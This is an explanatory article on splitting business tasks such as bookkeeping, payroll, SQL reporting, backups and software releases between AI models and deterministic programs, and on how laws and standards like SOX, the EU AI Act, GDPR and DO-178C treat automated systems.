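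The structure of the work may explain part of the difference. A shop can handle Tuesday's orders correctly after a mistake on Monday, but a ledger carries Monday's error into later balances. If so, checking and closing each month's books before starting the next matters more than limiting the number of steps.

Some firms divide the financial close into narrow jobs. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for asset accounting, for mismatches between goods and invoices, and for clearing open items using matching rules. If the matching rules are complete, an ordinary program can clear those items. An agent is more useful for the exceptions, such as an invoice for 12 pallets when the warehouse received 11.

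Payroll work needs to be split the same way. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, agents paid a full monthly salary twice a month to staff who should have been paid every two weeks. Someone with a monthly salary of $5,200 earns $62,400 a year and should receive $2,400 in each of 26 pay periods. The agents would have paid that person $5,200 twice a month, or $10,400 in total. A payroll program that divides the yearly salary by 26 can't make this mistake if the salary and schedule in its records are right.

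Those records still need checking even with stronger models. Misreading or poor judgement caused 85% of the faulty attempts by the Claude and GPT agents in *MBABench-2.0*, and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For the other models, the shares were 52% and 47%.

### Questions put to a database

Managers increasingly ask questions in ordinary language and have a model write the query in SQL, the standard database language. A query that only reads data needs no undo, but a wrong answer can look perfectly normal. Suppose a shop sold one order for 300 dollars, sent in one parcel, and another for 200, sent in two. A model asked for total sales of shipped orders might write:

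```
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders o JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.id;
```

The query returns 700 dollars instead of 500 every time, because joining the tables repeats the second order for each parcel.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether a manager can rely on the query. When Lei and colleagues introduced Spider 2.0 in 2024, with tasks based on real company databases, an agent using o1-preview solved 21.3% of them, compared with 91.2% on the older Spider test. Scores have risen a great deal since, but a high score doesn't show reliability if the benchmark's own answers are faulty. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and colleagues (2026) found errors in 62.8% of the examples they examined from one version of Spider 2.0 and 52.8% of those from a version of BIRD, another widely used test.

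For a monthly sales report, an analyst should check the query once and save it so a program can run it every month. For a one-off question, the model can write a new query, and a program can compare its total with the ledger. The database account should have read-only access, limited to the tables the manager may see.

### Deletion, backups and access

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second series of the television show *The Challenge Sverige*. The sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the claim.

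Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the series and that no AI was involved. The backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but editors had to cut the series again, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. In *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), Euronews put the loss at hundreds of days of work.

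The controls that would have saved the series work regardless of who pressed delete. A program could have blocked deletion of the edit until it had restored a copy elsewhere and confirmed that the files opened. Backing up only the raw footage protects what nobody can film again, but not the months of editing. PocketOS also couldn't reach the backups that mattered when it needed them.

Database changes can follow the same sequence. The model writes the change, a program runs it on a recent copy and counts the affected rows, and a person compares that count with the request. If a request to close 12 accounts would change 12,000 rows, the program stops.

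Access rights determine how much damage any of these mistakes can do, so an agent should never be able to extend its own access. Suppose a contractor asks for access to the payroll folder to fix one report. A model can suggest read access to that report for seven days. A program then checks that the contractor's role allows it, requests the folder owner's approval, and removes the access when the seven days end. When an employee leaves, a program should remove their access as soon as the personnel record changes, because that step needs no interpretation.

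### Deployment and fault diagnosis

Models now write much of the code that firms release, and small omissions become serious problems at release. Google's DORA research group surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report and found that teams using more AI delivered software faster but less stably. In its 2024 report, the group estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% lower stability. These are correlations from surveys, so other differences between teams may explain part of them.

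A failure at the trading firm Knight Capital shows why a program should carry out the release. In 2012 a technician copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. When the market opened, old code on the eighth began sending orders without stopping. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars. A deployment program could have compared all eight servers and blocked trading if they didn't match.

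Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the old code to run there as well. A model can list possible causes of a fault without doing harm, but acting on a wrong diagnosis can spread the fault. Testing the suggested repair on one server is safer, with a program that monitors the error rate and can undo the repair. Knight also needed a way to stop all trading at once, which doesn't require a diagnosis.

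Releasing in stages limits the damage from errors that testing missed. If a service handles 200,000 requests an hour and a new version fails on 5% of them, a full release causes 10,000 failures an hour. A release to 1% of users causes 100, which is still enough to notice.

### When fixed rules are the wrong aim

Bench, a US bookkeeping firm, planned to have engineers automate each client request until its system could reconcile accounts on its own. It raised $100 million and gained nearly 40,000 customers. After 13 years it decided that automating accounting this way was too hard and closed its platform in December 2024, Public Accountant reports. Other problems may have contributed, but accounting is known to be hard to automate with fixed rules. A payment to Uber may be a travel expense at one firm and a direct cost of sales at another, and a fixed rule has to anticipate every such case.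 Rules alone also did badly on varied invoices in the tests by Trooskens and colleagues.

Models handle this variety better, and they are improving. In 2025 the accounting software company Digits tested 19 general models on 17,792 transactions from small businesses, and none reached 70% accuracy. In a later test on 2,000 transactions, described in Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, leading models did better than outsourced accountants. The two tests used different transactions, so the scores don't measure the improvement exactly, and Digits sells a competing product. Its earlier work also found that models made fewer errors when a rule limited them to choosing among accounts the client actually uses.

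Rules that fit the work badly can also lead staff to take unsafe shortcuts. Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied hospital systems in which nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine before giving a dose. The check is deterministic and catches mistakes, but wristbands were sometimes unreadable, medicines arrived without barcodes and batteries ran out. The researchers found 15 kinds of workaround, including attaching copies of patients' barcodes to carts and doorframes. When nurses scanned these copies, a match no longer showed that the right patient was there.

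An office can create the same problem by refusing every invoice without an order number. Staff who need an urgent repair may enter the number of an old order, which passes the check and corrupts the record. A better form accepts "no order", has the model suggest a reason from the correspondence, and sends the case to someone with authority to approve it.

### What law and standards require

Laws and standards on automated systems seldom ask for the same output twice. Most of them ask for records, explanations or evidence of testing.

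| Requirement | Repeatable output | Reconstructable record | Explanation | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on financial reporting | No | Yes | Evidence for auditors | Reasonable assurance, without a number |
| US bank guidance on model risk | No | Recommended | Of the model's design, recommended | Limits that the bank sets |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Automatic logs | For people affected by certain decisions | Appropriate accuracy, without a general number |
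| EU data protection law (GDPR) | No | No specific log | Yes | No |
| Aircraft software, DO-178C | Of the build | Yes | Links from requirements to code and tests | No number for software |
| Medical software, IEC 62304 | No | Yes | Links from requirements to tests | No number for software |

US securities law requires listed companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately "in reasonable detail". Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires managers to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. Those controls must give reasonable assurance, not certainty. A model may therefore suggest entries, but the company needs evidence that its controls would prevent or catch a material error.

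Auditors treat fully automated controls more leniently. Under the US auditing standard AS 2201, an auditor who has tested such a control can sometimes rely on that test in later years, if the program hasn't changed and the company manages program changes well. A fixed rule that blocks duplicate payments easily meets these conditions. A hosted model is harder to qualify because its provider may update it, so moving a control from a model into code can reduce audit work even if the model is accurate.

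The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance in April, recommends that banks validate a model before use, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor it afterwards. It excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no statistical or economic theory behind them, as well as generative and agentic AI, which it considers too new. A bank's payroll program and its language-model agent therefore both fall outside the guidance, but the bank must still choose suitable controls for them. The guidance isn't enforceable and is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, another US bank regulator, announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

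The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace how the system operated. Providers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants, but normally not sorting invoices. The Act also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently at an appropriate level of accuracy, which they can do even if their wording varies between runs.

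These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley notes that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as loan refusals, only in certain cases. The person affected can usually ask for human review, and can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If code applies the lending rule, the lender can say, for example, that an income 200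 euros higher would have passed. If a model decides and its answer varies between runs, the lender may not be able to truthfully say anything of this kind.

Aircraft software comes closest to demanding determinism. DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for it, requires developers to be able to rebuild exactly the same program from archived files. It sets more objectives as the possible harm grows, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This test works for a line such as "if the aircraft is on the ground and the lever is down", but it would reveal little about a neural network, whose behaviour lies mostly in its weights. A model can still help write the code if people verify the result to the full standard.

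Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, as amended in 2015, developers assign software a safety class by assuming it will fail and considering the harm that could follow. Protection outside the software can lower the class. For example, a separate mechanical limit on an infusion pump's dose may prevent a software fault from causing serious injury, in which case the software needs less rigorous development.
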